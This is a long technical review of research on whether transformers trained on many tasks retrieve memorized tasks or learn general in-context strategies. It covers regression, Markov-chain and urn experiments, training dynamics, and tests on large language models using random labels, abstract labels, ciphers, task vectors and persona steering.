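Predictions under squared error reveal only the average of the tasks that a network treats as possible, and very different sets of tasks can have the same average. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with two priors over a two-dimensional regression vector. One is a normal distribution, and the other gives more weight to vectors in which some entries are zero. After the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$, the average vector is $(0.5,0.5)$ under both priors. The plausible vectors form one cluster around this average under the normal prior,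 but two clusters under the other, with most of the effect in one entry or the other. For the query $(1,-1)$, the average prediction is 0 under both priors, although under the second the target is likely to be well above or well below 0.

In July 2026, Aswadi and colleagues recovered the full distribution with predictive Monte Carlo, in which a network continues a sequence by generating its own targets. Each regression prompt contained eight input-output pairs. The network added 56 more by sampling targets for new random inputs, and the team fitted a vector to the whole sequence by least squares. They did this 100 times for each prompt and 3,000 times with no prompt.

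The spread of the vectors estimates the network's implied posterior after the prompt, or its implied prior if there was no prompt. Suppose a predictor does exact retrieval with seen tasks at −1 and +1 and gets no prompt. The first sampled target will usually fit one task better than the other. The predictor then conditions on this target as if it were real data, which makes further targets from the same task more likely. Each continuation settles on −1 or +1, and over many repetitions about half settle on each. Continuations from exact ridge regression would instead settle on values spread over a normal distribution. The continuations therefore make the two predictors easy to distinguish, even though their average predictions are the same before any example arrives.

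The method requires a network that outputs a distribution, but the transformers in the original regression experiment output a single number. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divided the range of targets into 256 intervals and trained two-layer transformers to predict the probability of each. The finite length of the sequences adds some imprecision. With 64 pairs, 8 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, least squares has a typical error of about 0.07 per coordinate, small compared with the training vectors' standard deviation of 1.

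They compared the recovered vectors $U$ with samples $V$ from each ideal posterior using the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert U-V\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert U-U'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert V-V'\rVert ,$$

where $U'$ and $V'$ are further independent samples. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so it detects differences that the averages miss.

For a network trained on eight tasks, the posterior recovered from a seen-task prompt closely matched the retrieval predictor's, but the one recovered from a held-out-task prompt matched neither ideal posterior. On both kinds of prompt, the recovered posterior was closer to the general posterior in networks trained on more tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks came close to the general posterior during training and later moved towards retrieval. At high task diversity, it was again hard to tell whether the network's implied prior was closer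 to the retrieval prior or the general prior.

The mismatch on held-out tasks is the most interesting result and the hardest to interpret. The network may do something other than retrieval or general learning when no seen task fits, or the method may fail on these prompts. The method assumes that the order of the examples does not affect the probability of a sequence, or at least that this becomes true as the sequence grows. A trained transformer may not satisfy this assumption, although an exact Bayesian predictor does. Aswadi and colleagues did not test it because no practical test exists yet. A study of TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, found that it violates two conditions that would guarantee the assumption, and tests of other such conditions were inconclusive.

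If the recovered distribution matches a known posterior, that is evidence that the method worked. We can't confirm the method this way for a network that follows neither ideal predictor, which is the most interesting case in the middle range. Repeating the procedure with the prompt's examples in different orders would be a partial check. If the recovered distribution changed substantially, the assumption would be false for that network, but even if it didn't change, the assumption could still fail during the continuation.

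### When outputs are not enough

If two networks give the same answer to every prompt, testing their outputs cannot show whether they compute it differently. One might compute the retrieval and general predictions in separate circuits and average them, while the other reaches the same number through a single procedure. This difference does not matter for measuring how well a network handles new tasks, but it does matter for claims that two strategies coexist or compete, since those are claims about the computation.

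In Gibson and colleagues' Markov networks, attention patterns marked out the same regions as the outputs. Such patterns are a first step toward identifying a network's strategy but are not enough on their own, because the group's simplified model could either retrieve or generalize while averaging evenly over the context.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. If transplanting a task vector makes a network predict according to another seen task, the vector helps cause the prediction. To show that a network contains two strategies, an experimenter should find one component whose removal harms performance on seen tasks but not new ones, and another whose removal does the reverse. Failing to find such a pair does not prove that there is only one strategy, because two strategies can share a layer.

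### A sufficient set of tests

For networks trained on a known list of tasks, four steps should be enough to separate the strategies in the first table.

1. **Losses.** Measure the loss after every number of examples on seen, held-out and outside tasks, with several sequences per task. Do this for several random seeds and several points in training, and plot the two ideal predictors and a constant prediction alongside. This identifies fixed memorization and pure retrieval, and separates confined from general learning.
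2. **Distances.** For networks that remain in between, compute the distance to each ideal predictor and the error left after the best weighted average. Look at individual contexts as well as averages, to distinguish a network that averages from one that switches.
3. **Changes with context.** Follow the implied regression vector as examples accumulate, using held-out tasks at different distances from the nearest seen one. A fixed average stays partway to the retrieval estimate. Stored regions produce a pull towards nearby seen tasks that fades slowly, and a mixture with updated weights drops retrieval much faster.
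4. **Interventions.** If two explanations still predict the same outputs, or if the claim is about separate circuits, disable or transplant the relevant components and repeat the loss measurements on all three kinds of task.

The second and third steps require formulas for both ideal predictors, which exist for regression, urns and Markov chains. When the general predictor has no formula, a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks can replace it, as in the regression experiments with Laplace-distributed vectors. But that network also makes errors, so small distances from it are hard to interpret.

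## Does the middle range last with more training?

For any finite list of training tasks, the retrieval predictor has the lowest possible training loss. A network that behaves differently at the end of a run may have stopped changing, or it may still be moving toward retrieval. In some runs, the network handles held-out tasks well for a while, then loses this ability as it specializes in the training tasks. Researchers agree that this transient generalization happens with moderate numbers of tasks. They disagree about whether it also happens with large numbers, where networks are still close to the general predictor when training ends.

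### More data from the same tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained their regression networks on more sequences from the same fixed lists of tasks by raising the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1,024, while keeping the main experiment's 500,000 training steps. One would expect the extra data to bring every network closer to retrieval, since each task appears more often.

With 2^10 to 2^14 (1,024 to 16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the networks away from ridge regression on both seen and held-out tasks. With 2^15 (32,768) or more tasks, it moved them closer to ridge, even though retrieval would have given a lower training loss. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same turning point. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task, the smooth crossover would become abrupt, with networks ending up at retrieval below the turning point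 and at ridge above it.

Doubling the number of tasks halves how often a network sees each one, but this can't fully explain why networks trained on different numbers of tasks behave differently. At 2^14 tasks, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 increased the number of sequences per task from about 7,800 to 15,600 and moved the network away from ridge. At 2^15 tasks, raising it from 512 to 1,024 covered the same range per task but moved the network towards ridge. Too little training could still be the explanation, but only if each task needs more training when there are more tasks.

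To check further for undertraining, the team trained a smaller, four-layer network for up to two million steps. Its turning point was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and quadrupling the training did not shift it. With up to 2^10 tasks, the network's distance from ridge fell to a minimum and then rose as the network approached retrieval. The number of steps needed to reach the minimum grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks delayed the minimum by only about 39%. Above 2^10 tasks, the distance kept falling until the end of the run. Above the turning point, the learning curves closely resembled that of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

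The networks' weights support the same interpretation. If two networks have found unrelated solutions, a network with weights halfway between theirs usually performs badly. Raventós and colleagues found a large drop in performance between the network trained on unlimited tasks and those trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks, but no such drop between it and networks trained on many tasks.

The team acknowledges one remaining weakness. Their schedule raised the learning rate (the size of each weight update) during the first half of training and lowered it during the second, so a slow move towards retrieval late in a run could have stalled because the updates had become too small.

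### Networks that pass through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on task lists of different lengths for 150,000 steps, holding the learning rate constant after the first 50,000. They measured the loss on held-out tasks throughout. With 16 to 128 training tasks, this loss fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the retrieval predictor. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this effect earlier.

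| Training tasks | Step with the lowest held-out loss | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Retrieval |
| 64 | 9,200 | Retrieval |
| 128 | 14,700 | Retrieval |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors, but their training loss was still falling very slowly. Their final position therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

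To trace each network's path through training, Carroll and colleagues compared predictions at about 2,200 moments in every run. Each list of tasks contained all the tasks in the shorter lists, so every network trained on the same first task. At each moment, they gave the network the same 512 sequences from that task and recorded its predictions at all 16 positions. The resulting 8,192 numbers represent the network at that moment as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.

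They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the points from all runs together. In a plot of the first two directions, each training run is a curve, and each ideal predictor is a fixed point that the curve may approach. The first direction mostly tracks how far the loss on the shared task has fallen. The second tracks the difference between retrieval and ridge, although the analysis included neither predictor.

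With few training tasks, the curve goes straight to retrieval. With more tasks, it bends further towards ridge before turning back. With 362 or more, it goes to ridge and stays there until training ends. All these predictions are for a task seen in training, so the move towards ridge affects the network's predictions on its training tasks as well as on new ones.

The picture warrants some caution because the two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis produces smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the turn in their curves because it coincides with the lowest loss on held-out tasks.

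They explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ training samples, the log odds in favour of the ridge solution over the retrieval solution are approximately

$$-n\,\Delta L+\Delta\lambda\,\log n .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which retrieval lowers the training loss, and $\Delta\lambda$ is its additional complexity. A solution's complexity is roughly the number of parameters that must be set precisely. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, ridge can be favored at first, but retrieval must eventually replace it. With $\Delta L=0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda=50$, for example, the switch happens at about 55,000 samples. If a longer list halves $\Delta L$, the switch happens at about 117,000, and later still if the longer list also makes retrieval more complex.

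The team's complexity estimates partly support this. Among networks that ended at retrieval, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, possibly because the networks had not fully learned retrieval.

A harder problem is that this account implies every network will eventually leave ridge, whatever the number of tasks, but some of the networks Carroll and colleagues trained did not. They consider several possible reasons. The networks might lack the capacity to implement retrieval well enough, need more training, or lose their ability to change late in training. Gradient descent might also differ from Bayesian inference in some relevant way. The number of tasks above which networks stayed at ridge was slightly lower for smaller networks, which fits a limit on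 storage, but the team reaches no firm conclusion.

The case with 512 tasks is ambiguous. Its held-out loss was lowest less than a quarter of the way through the run but had hardly risen by the end. The small rise could be the start of a very slow departure from the middle range, or chance variation in a nearly flat curve.

### A slow drift towards retrieval

Wurgaft and colleagues argue for the slow departure. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks performed well on held-out tasks for all 100,000 training steps, but their relative distance kept moving slowly towards retrieval. They say this refutes the claim that, above a threshold, networks only get closer to ridge.

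The two groups measured different things, so both can be right. For example, ridge might predict 0 on a prompt where retrieval predicts 1. The network's prediction could combine a weight on retrieval with some unrelated error, and training could change both.

| Stage of training | Weight on retrieval | Unrelated squared error | Squared distance from ridge | Squared distance from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
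| Earlier | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Later | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The weight on retrieval has tripled, yet the network is closer to ridge than before because the unrelated error has shrunk. Wurgaft and colleagues report this pattern. The network's absolute distances from retrieval and ridge both fell, and the distance from retrieval fell faster. Once the unrelated error is almost gone, any further increase in the weight on retrieval must move the network away from ridge. They saw the network move away from ridge with 64 tasks. They expect the same with 256 and 512 tasks, but those runs ended before they observed it.

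The regression runs used 256 and 512 tasks, which is also far below the turning point that Raventós and colleagues found. In that range, their networks moved towards retrieval with more data. The architectures differ, so the numbers of tasks are not directly comparable, but the regression runs do not test what happens above 2^14 tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues' more general argument comes from their formula for the weight on retrieval, which depends on the number of training steps and the number of tasks $D$. Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the network is halfway between the two predictors:

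$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

A longer list increases the numerator, because the retrieval predictor has more tasks to store. It also shrinks $\Delta L$, because the two predictors become more alike. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, and doubling the list raised the numerator by 40% and halved $\Delta L$, the time would grow almost eightfold.

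In the urn task, the measured times did grow faster than the number of tasks. They followed the formula well at first, but the last two transitions departed from it as the networks' progress towards retrieval slowed. The faster growth does not conflict with the exponent of 0.47 found by Raventós and colleagues, because that exponent describes when a network is closest to ridge. A network can start moving away from ridge early and still take very long to get halfway to retrieval. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, too, the step with the lowest held-out loss grew slightly more slowly than the number of tasks, roughly as its 0.9th power between 16 and 256 tasks.

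Faster-than-linear growth can also explain the earlier comparison at equal data per task. If each task needs more training when the list of tasks is longer, 15,600 sequences per task could be enough to start the move to retrieval with 2^14 tasks but too few with 2^15.

The number of tasks does not set the time alone, since the arrangement of the tasks also mattered in Turnbull and Simon's experiments.

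For any finite list of tasks, $\Delta L$ is above zero and $N^*$ is finite, so on this account general behaviour is in principle temporary. But with enough tasks $\Delta L$ becomes tiny, and Wurgaft and colleagues point out that $N^*$ could then approach infinity. In that case, their view and the threshold view imply the same behaviour in any training run of practical length.

Another of their results suggests that a network can get stuck between the predictors. According to the formula, the weight on retrieval should climb to 1, but with a constant learning rate it often levelled off well before that. Gradually lowering the learning rate took some networks further, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it worked when the team raised the learning rate over the first 500 steps but not over the first 5,000, and longer runs could level off again. So intermediate behaviour can last a long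 time even when the loss still favours retrieval, and how long depends on details of the training schedule.

### Two boundaries with different causes

Gibson and colleagues suggest that people in this dispute are confusing two thresholds. All their Markov networks begin with a crude general strategy, predicting from how often each state appears in the context. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then move gradually to retrieval and never form an induction head. With more chains, the induction head appears abruptly, and the network predicts new chains about as well as possible. Retrieval later replaces this ability in networks trained on up to about 7,000 chains, but Gibson and colleagues expect the ability to persist above that number.

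They attribute the lower boundary to a race between circuits, an idea that goes back to Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (2024). Nguyen and Reddy's task resembles Wurgaft and colleagues' classification task. The network sees 100 labelled items in its context, then a copy of one of them without its label. An attention layer can find the matching item and copy its label, while a feedforward block can memorize the labels of all items. Networks changed from memorizing to copying at around 10,000 items.

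Nguyen and Reddy simplified the network so that the outputs of the two parts just add up. Two numbers then describe copying: $\beta$, which measures how sharply attention picks out the match, and $w$, the weight on the copied label. Early in training they change as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the context and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the feedforward block still gives to the wrong label. Copying grows slowly at first and then takes off, because its growth rate contains $e^{\beta}$. As the feedforward block memorizes, $c_1$ falls and copying slows down. If memorizing finishes first, $c_1$ reaches zero and copying never forms.

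Memorizing takes longer with more items, so copying can form first. A network can therefore end up copying even if it has enough capacity to memorize every label. If it lacks that capacity, $c_1$ never reaches zero, and copying must form eventually. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' experiments on the speed of each circuit moved the lower boundary as expected, which supports the same explanation.

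The strategy that develops first does not always last. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, copying faded in very long runs, provided that they penalized large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the feedforward block. Both strategies can label nearly every training item correctly in this task, so abandoning copying would do little to lower the training loss. In regression, retrieval has a lower training loss than ridge, and Carroll and colleagues' networks stopped using ridge without any penalty on their weights. Pure retrieval does not always replace a strategy that fades, and in Singh and colleagues' character task a hybrid strategy took over instead.

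For the upper boundary, Gibson and colleagues measured how long each network took, after forming an induction head, to push its training loss below that of the general predictor. A network can do this only by memorizing something about its chains. The waiting time contained a part that grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(7000-K)^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of chains. This part is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and nine times as long again for 6,000. At 7,000 it becomes infinite. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to storage, mainly in the feedforward block that turns a task vector into transition probabilities.

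Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 7,000 from a curve fitted to the median of four runs at each number of chains. Over the range they could measure, a wait that becomes infinite at 7,000 chains may look much like one that keeps growing faster than linearly, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. The two differ clearly only above 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues also note that the training loss keeps declining slowly, so a network that seems to have settled could still change later.

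Their measure marks when a network starts to benefit from memorizing, which can be long before it retrieves every chain. The team's extrapolated curves suggest that the share of memorized chains levels off below 100% in networks trained on more than about 256 chains. If so, the upper part of the middle range includes a lasting state in which a network has memorized some chains and treats the rest as new.

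The regression results only partly fit a storage limit. When Raventós and colleagues made their four-layer network wider or deeper, its turning point rose to a higher number of tasks, as a storage limit implies. Widening the eight-layer network had no effect, and they suspect that capacity no longer affects the turning point at that size. But in Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, the limit rose with the size of the task vector and the depth of the decoder. Penalizing large weights lowered the turning point, which is compatible with either a storage limit or a preference for simpler solutions.

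### When retrieval seems to come first

In regression and in the middle range of the Markov experiments, general behaviour comes before retrieval, but the order seems to be reversed in Yan and colleagues' networks. Early in training, their hidden states for held-out tasks lay largely in the plane of the task vectors for three common tasks. The states left this plane later, and only when the training set included many rare tasks.

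Task frequency is the most likely reason. Each of the three common tasks made up 30% of the training data. With 1,000 rare tasks sharing the remaining 10%, a common task would appear 3,000 times as often as a rare one. Three tasks are very quick to memorize, so the network should learn to retrieve them before it learns a general strategy. The rare tasks still contribute to the loss, and a general strategy reduces that loss long before the network can memorize each of them. When all tasks are equally common and numerous, there is no small group to memorize first, so the general strategy is the quickest way to improve on all of them and can come before retrieval.

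The amount of data per rare task also matters, since the shift to general learning did not appear when Yan and colleagues held that amount constant. General learning in these networks may therefore depend on the network seeing too little data from each rare task to memorize it. If so, much longer training could let the network memorize the rare tasks too, and general learning might fade as it does in regression.

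The groups also measured different things. The position of a hidden state is indirect evidence about strategy. Early in training, hidden states may vary in only a few directions, so the states for new tasks could lie in the same plane as those for common tasks even if the network does not treat a new task as a common one. Predictions can also be unclear at this stage. Early in training, Gibson and colleagues' networks resembled both retrieval and inference. The apparent conflict would be stronger if predictions on held-out tasks also matched retrieval first and the general predictor later.

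### Training runs that could settle the dispute

The most direct test is a much longer run above the threshold. In the original regression experiment, each of 64 tasks received two million sequences. Giving each of 2^15 tasks that many would take about 66 billion sequences, 512 times the original run. Testing the four-layer network would take less compute because its threshold is lower. Two million sequences for each of 2^12 tasks would be about eight times its longest run so far. If the training needed per task grows with the number of tasks, even two million sequences per task could be too few, so a run that stays near ridge would count against the drift view but wouldn't refute it.

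Such a run should track both the weight on retrieval and the absolute distance from ridge, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. It also needs a control network, trained on unlimited tasks and scored against the same list. That network has no list to memorize, so any drift in its score comes from the measurement. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the network with the finite list should move steadily away from the control and eventually from ridge, whereas the threshold view predicts that it will stay close to the control.

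Another experiment would be to train a network to imitate the retrieval predictor for 2^15 tasks, then switch to ordinary training on those tasks. If the network can't imitate retrieval well enough to beat ridge on seen tasks, even with long training, limited storage is the likely explanation. If it can, and keeps beating ridge after the switch, then storage is not the obstacle, and ordinary networks stay near ridge because training doesn't move them away from it in the time available. A return to ridge after the switch would be the most surprising result, since it would mean that training leads to the solution with the higher loss for some reason other than speed or storage.

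For Markov chains, the informative runs are just above the proposed limit, at perhaps 8,000 and 12,000 chains. If limited storage in the decoder causes the limit, the standard network's training loss should never fall below the general predictor's, however long it trains, but the loss of a network with a deeper second feedforward block should.

To explain the order in Yan and colleagues' networks, an experimenter could lower the share of the common tasks step by step until all tasks are equally frequent, while keeping the number of sequences per rare task fixed. Comparing the networks' predictions on held-out tasks with those of both ideal predictors from the start of training would show whether retrieval comes first and whether that order disappears as the frequencies even out.

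## Do large language models retrieve tasks or learn them?

The definitions of the strategies described so far rely on a known list of training tasks, which researchers lack for large language models. Even if developers publish the training text, it is too large for anyone to rule out that it contains something like a given test, as Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Illusion or Algorithm?* They cite contamination levels of 1% to 45% in widely used benchmarks. Text with similar word statistics may also be enough to make a test familiar, even if the test never appears word for word. Calling a task "held-out" is therefore a judgement about how unlikely it is to occur in ordinary text.

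Natural-language tasks also have no known prior, as Yan and colleagues note, so nobody can compute the exact posterior that a perfect retriever would follow. Researchers therefore can't score a language model by its distance from retrieval and from general learning. Instead, they alter familiar tasks so that retrieving a stored rule and learning a new one would give different answers.

### Examples with random labels

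In an early experiment of this kind, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) usually gave models 16 worked examples of a task, such as sentences labelled with their sentiment. The labels were correct in one condition and chosen at random from the possible labels in another. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, using two ways of scoring answers for each model.

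Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance by at most 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. If the models were learning the task from the examples, performance should have fallen much further. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from another source had a larger effect, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in all but one of the setups compared. Min and colleagues conclude that, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, the models did not learn new tasks. The examples indicated which task to perform, and the models already had the solution from training.

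Random labels are a weaker test than they seem, though, because they can hardly affect a network even when it uses every label. Suppose a network weighs only two rules for film reviews, the usual one and its reverse. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the usual rule and allows for 10% of labels being wrong. Each label that fits the usual rule multiplies the odds by 9, and each one that does not fit divides them by 9. About eight of 16 random labels fit, so the odds end up near where they began. If the labels were always wrong instead, three would be enough to make the reverse rule more likely.

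Min and colleagues also tested examples with only wrong labels. In three of four comparisons, these examples kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones. But two of the three used multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers do not form a rule that a network could learn. The other used a model that its developers had trained further on many tasks presented as lists of examples. In the fourth comparison, GPT-J, an ordinary language model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no examples. These results are averages, and the effect varied between datasets. On sentences about finance, even random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

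### Recognizing a task and learning its labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities. Task recognition, also called task retrieval, uses the example inputs and labels but not how they are paired. Task learning is the ability to learn a new pairing from the examples. The paper compares three versions of each of 16 classification datasets.

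| Version | Labels in the examples | Ability it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in ordinary words | Both |
| Random | Drawn at random from the ordinary labels | Recognition |
| Abstract | Correct, but with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol for each class | Learning |

In the abstract version, they also removed any wording that described the task and drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every test item.

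The experiments used three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were already as accurate with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. With 32, the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones.

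This explains much of Min and colleagues' result. Most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters, and replacing correct labels with random ones makes little difference in smaller models.

However, abstract labels still require little learning. A network can recognize sentiment classification from the inputs alone, because they are still film reviews. With two classes, it then only has to learn which label means positive, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the examples back to known concepts could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A network that does this resembles the regression networks that select a known family of functions and then fit the coefficients.

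In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore disguised the inputs by replacing part of the vocabulary with unrelated words of similar frequency. In the reversible version, a word always had the same replacement, so every "love" might become "today". In the irreversible version, each occurrence got a new random replacement. Both versions left the same words readable, so any retrieval based on those words should help equally in both. Better performance on the reversible version suggests that the model learned something about the substitutions from the examples.

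With 20 examples and a replacement rate of 60%, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly in the reversible version and 64.7% in the irreversible one. With 50 examples, the difference grew from 7.6 to 10.1 points. Across four models and four datasets, the difference ranged from −0.5 to 9.5 points and was mostly positive.

The model could have gained this advantage by learning that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive, without ever connecting the word to "love". That would still be learning from the context, but of a simpler kind than deciphering. The advantage was no larger in a model with 70 billion parameters, although that model did better on both versions. Pan and colleagues' finding that learning grows with model size may therefore not extend to every new mapping.

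### Copying random strings

Niu and colleagues removed meaning from the tasks by building them from random tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested LLaMA models and the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and has published checkpoints from throughout training. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random string, then unrelated tokens, then the beginning of the same string, which the model has to continue. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was at least 93% accurate. These strings almost certainly do not occur in the training text, so the models cannot have memorized the answers.

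But accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer, whereas a fully general copying procedure should work equally well for any token. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary list, where common tokens tend to come first. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing.

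Another of their tasks shows a sharper limit. Each example is a list of four random tokens followed by the token at one fixed position in the list, and the model has to give the token at that position in a new list.

| Position to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Last | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Picking one of the four tokens at random would give 25% accuracy. The models could copy from either end of the list but did little better than chance in the middle, a pattern that a general procedure for finding positions would not produce.

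Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorization nor a symbolic algorithm, which would work with any symbols. Of the categories seen in small networks, it most resembles confined learning, with gradual limits. The models handle new content, but only in some kinds of pattern and best with common tokens. Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, so copying may be a task the models saw in training and apply to new material.

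Evidence from inside language models supports the view that they use a more abstract procedure. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), Wessel traced a circuit for abstract rules, with stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval, in three model families. The circuit was already working before the models reached high accuracy. Individual attention heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Transplanting activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. These results suggest that examples strengthen a procedure the models had already learned in training. This is compatible with Niu and colleagues' results, which question how widely such a procedure works rather than whether it exists.

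### Competition during pretraining

In small networks, retrieval and general learning can compete during training. In *Investigating the Pre-training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same competition in language models. They applied Pan and colleagues' three versions to 16 checkpoints from each of several models, the largest with 65 billion parameters.

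They record competition between two neighbouring checkpoints if accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels move in opposite directions, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition is the loss in one divided by the gain in the other. For example, if recognition gains 2 points while learning loses 3, the intensity is 1.5.

In some models, competition occurred in more than half of the intervals. Across ten models, its average intensity had a correlation of −0.71 with final accuracy on ordinary prompts. Competition appeared earlier in larger Pythia models but was less intense, with one exception. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room for both abilities.

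These figures do not establish that one ability grows at the other's expense. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Model size could explain the correlation, because larger models tend to be more accurate and to show less competition. Unlike in transient generalization, the two scores rose and fell repeatedly. A stronger test would be to slow down one mechanism and check whether the other gains, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains.

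The two abilities seem to complement each other. Combining the checkpoint best at recognition with the one best at learning let two small models outperform a model with more than twice their parameters. However, combining different models often improves accuracy, whatever the reason for their differences.

### Task vectors for familiar and unnatural tasks

Yan and colleagues looked inside 12 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for the geometry they had found in small transformers. They used 12 familiar word tasks, such as translating from English to French or giving a country's capital, and an unnatural variant of each. In some variants, the answer was a simple change to the input word, such as its first letter or the word written twice. In others, the answer was the usual one spelled backwards or with digits in place of letters.

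They computed a task vector for each of the 12 familiar tasks from 100 prompts, then measured how much of the variation in new hidden states lay in the space these vectors span. With 20 examples in the prompt, this share peaked in the middle layers at 51% to 70% for familiar tasks, depending on the model. At the same layers, it was at most 12% for the unnatural variants in 11 of the 12 models.

The models identified familiar tasks after a few examples. Yan and colleagues fitted each hidden state as a weighted sum of five task vectors and checked whether the correct task had the largest weight. After one example, it did about as often as expected by chance. This rose to at least 97% of the time after four examples and 100% after 20. For the unnatural variants, the largest weight averaged only about 0.4 to 0.5, so the hidden states never came to match a single familiar task.

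The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where the share for unnatural variants was 41%. The share in that model was also 38% for ordinary prose with no task, so most of its overlap is unrelated to the task.

This control also limits what the main result can show. In the other 11 models, prose had almost no overlap with the 12 task vectors, much like the unnatural variants. A thirteenth familiar task might also have little overlap, and adding one would be a useful control. The low overlap suggests that the models do not treat an unnatural task as the nearest of the 12 familiar ones, but it does not show that they use a general learning procedure instead. Qwen2.5-7B solved 33% to 73% of the items in three unnatural variants, but its training data may well have included computer code with operations such as doubling a word.

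### Evidence for a persona

In a longer test, Yan and colleagues tracked how a model settles on a persona. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of first-person statements typical of one kind of person, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". They built task vectors for three personas (psychopathic, interested in science and agreeable) and fitted the hidden state at the cue as a weighted sum of the three vectors. The table shows the results for psychopathic statements.

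| Statements in the prompt | Weight on the correct persona | Share of variation the three vectors explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The weight starts at one third by construction, and its rise resembles a posterior concentrating on one seen task. But the three vectors explain little of the variation until the list is long. Yan and colleagues also built the vectors from prompts with 128 statements, so hidden states after 128 statements may resemble the vectors partly because the prompts are the same length.

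They describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational. They have not yet tested whether changing the persona weights changes what the model writes.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did intervene in a closely related setting, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a persona. The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so repeating one answer would not work. They also steered the model by adding a multiple $m$ of a persona vector to its hidden states. Their formula for the log odds that the model answers in character is

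$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m .$$

Here $b$ reflects the model's initial tendency, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ and $a$ set the strength of examples and steering. In exact Bayesian inference, the evidence from similar examples would grow in proportion to $N$, but the exponent $1-\alpha$ makes it grow more slowly.

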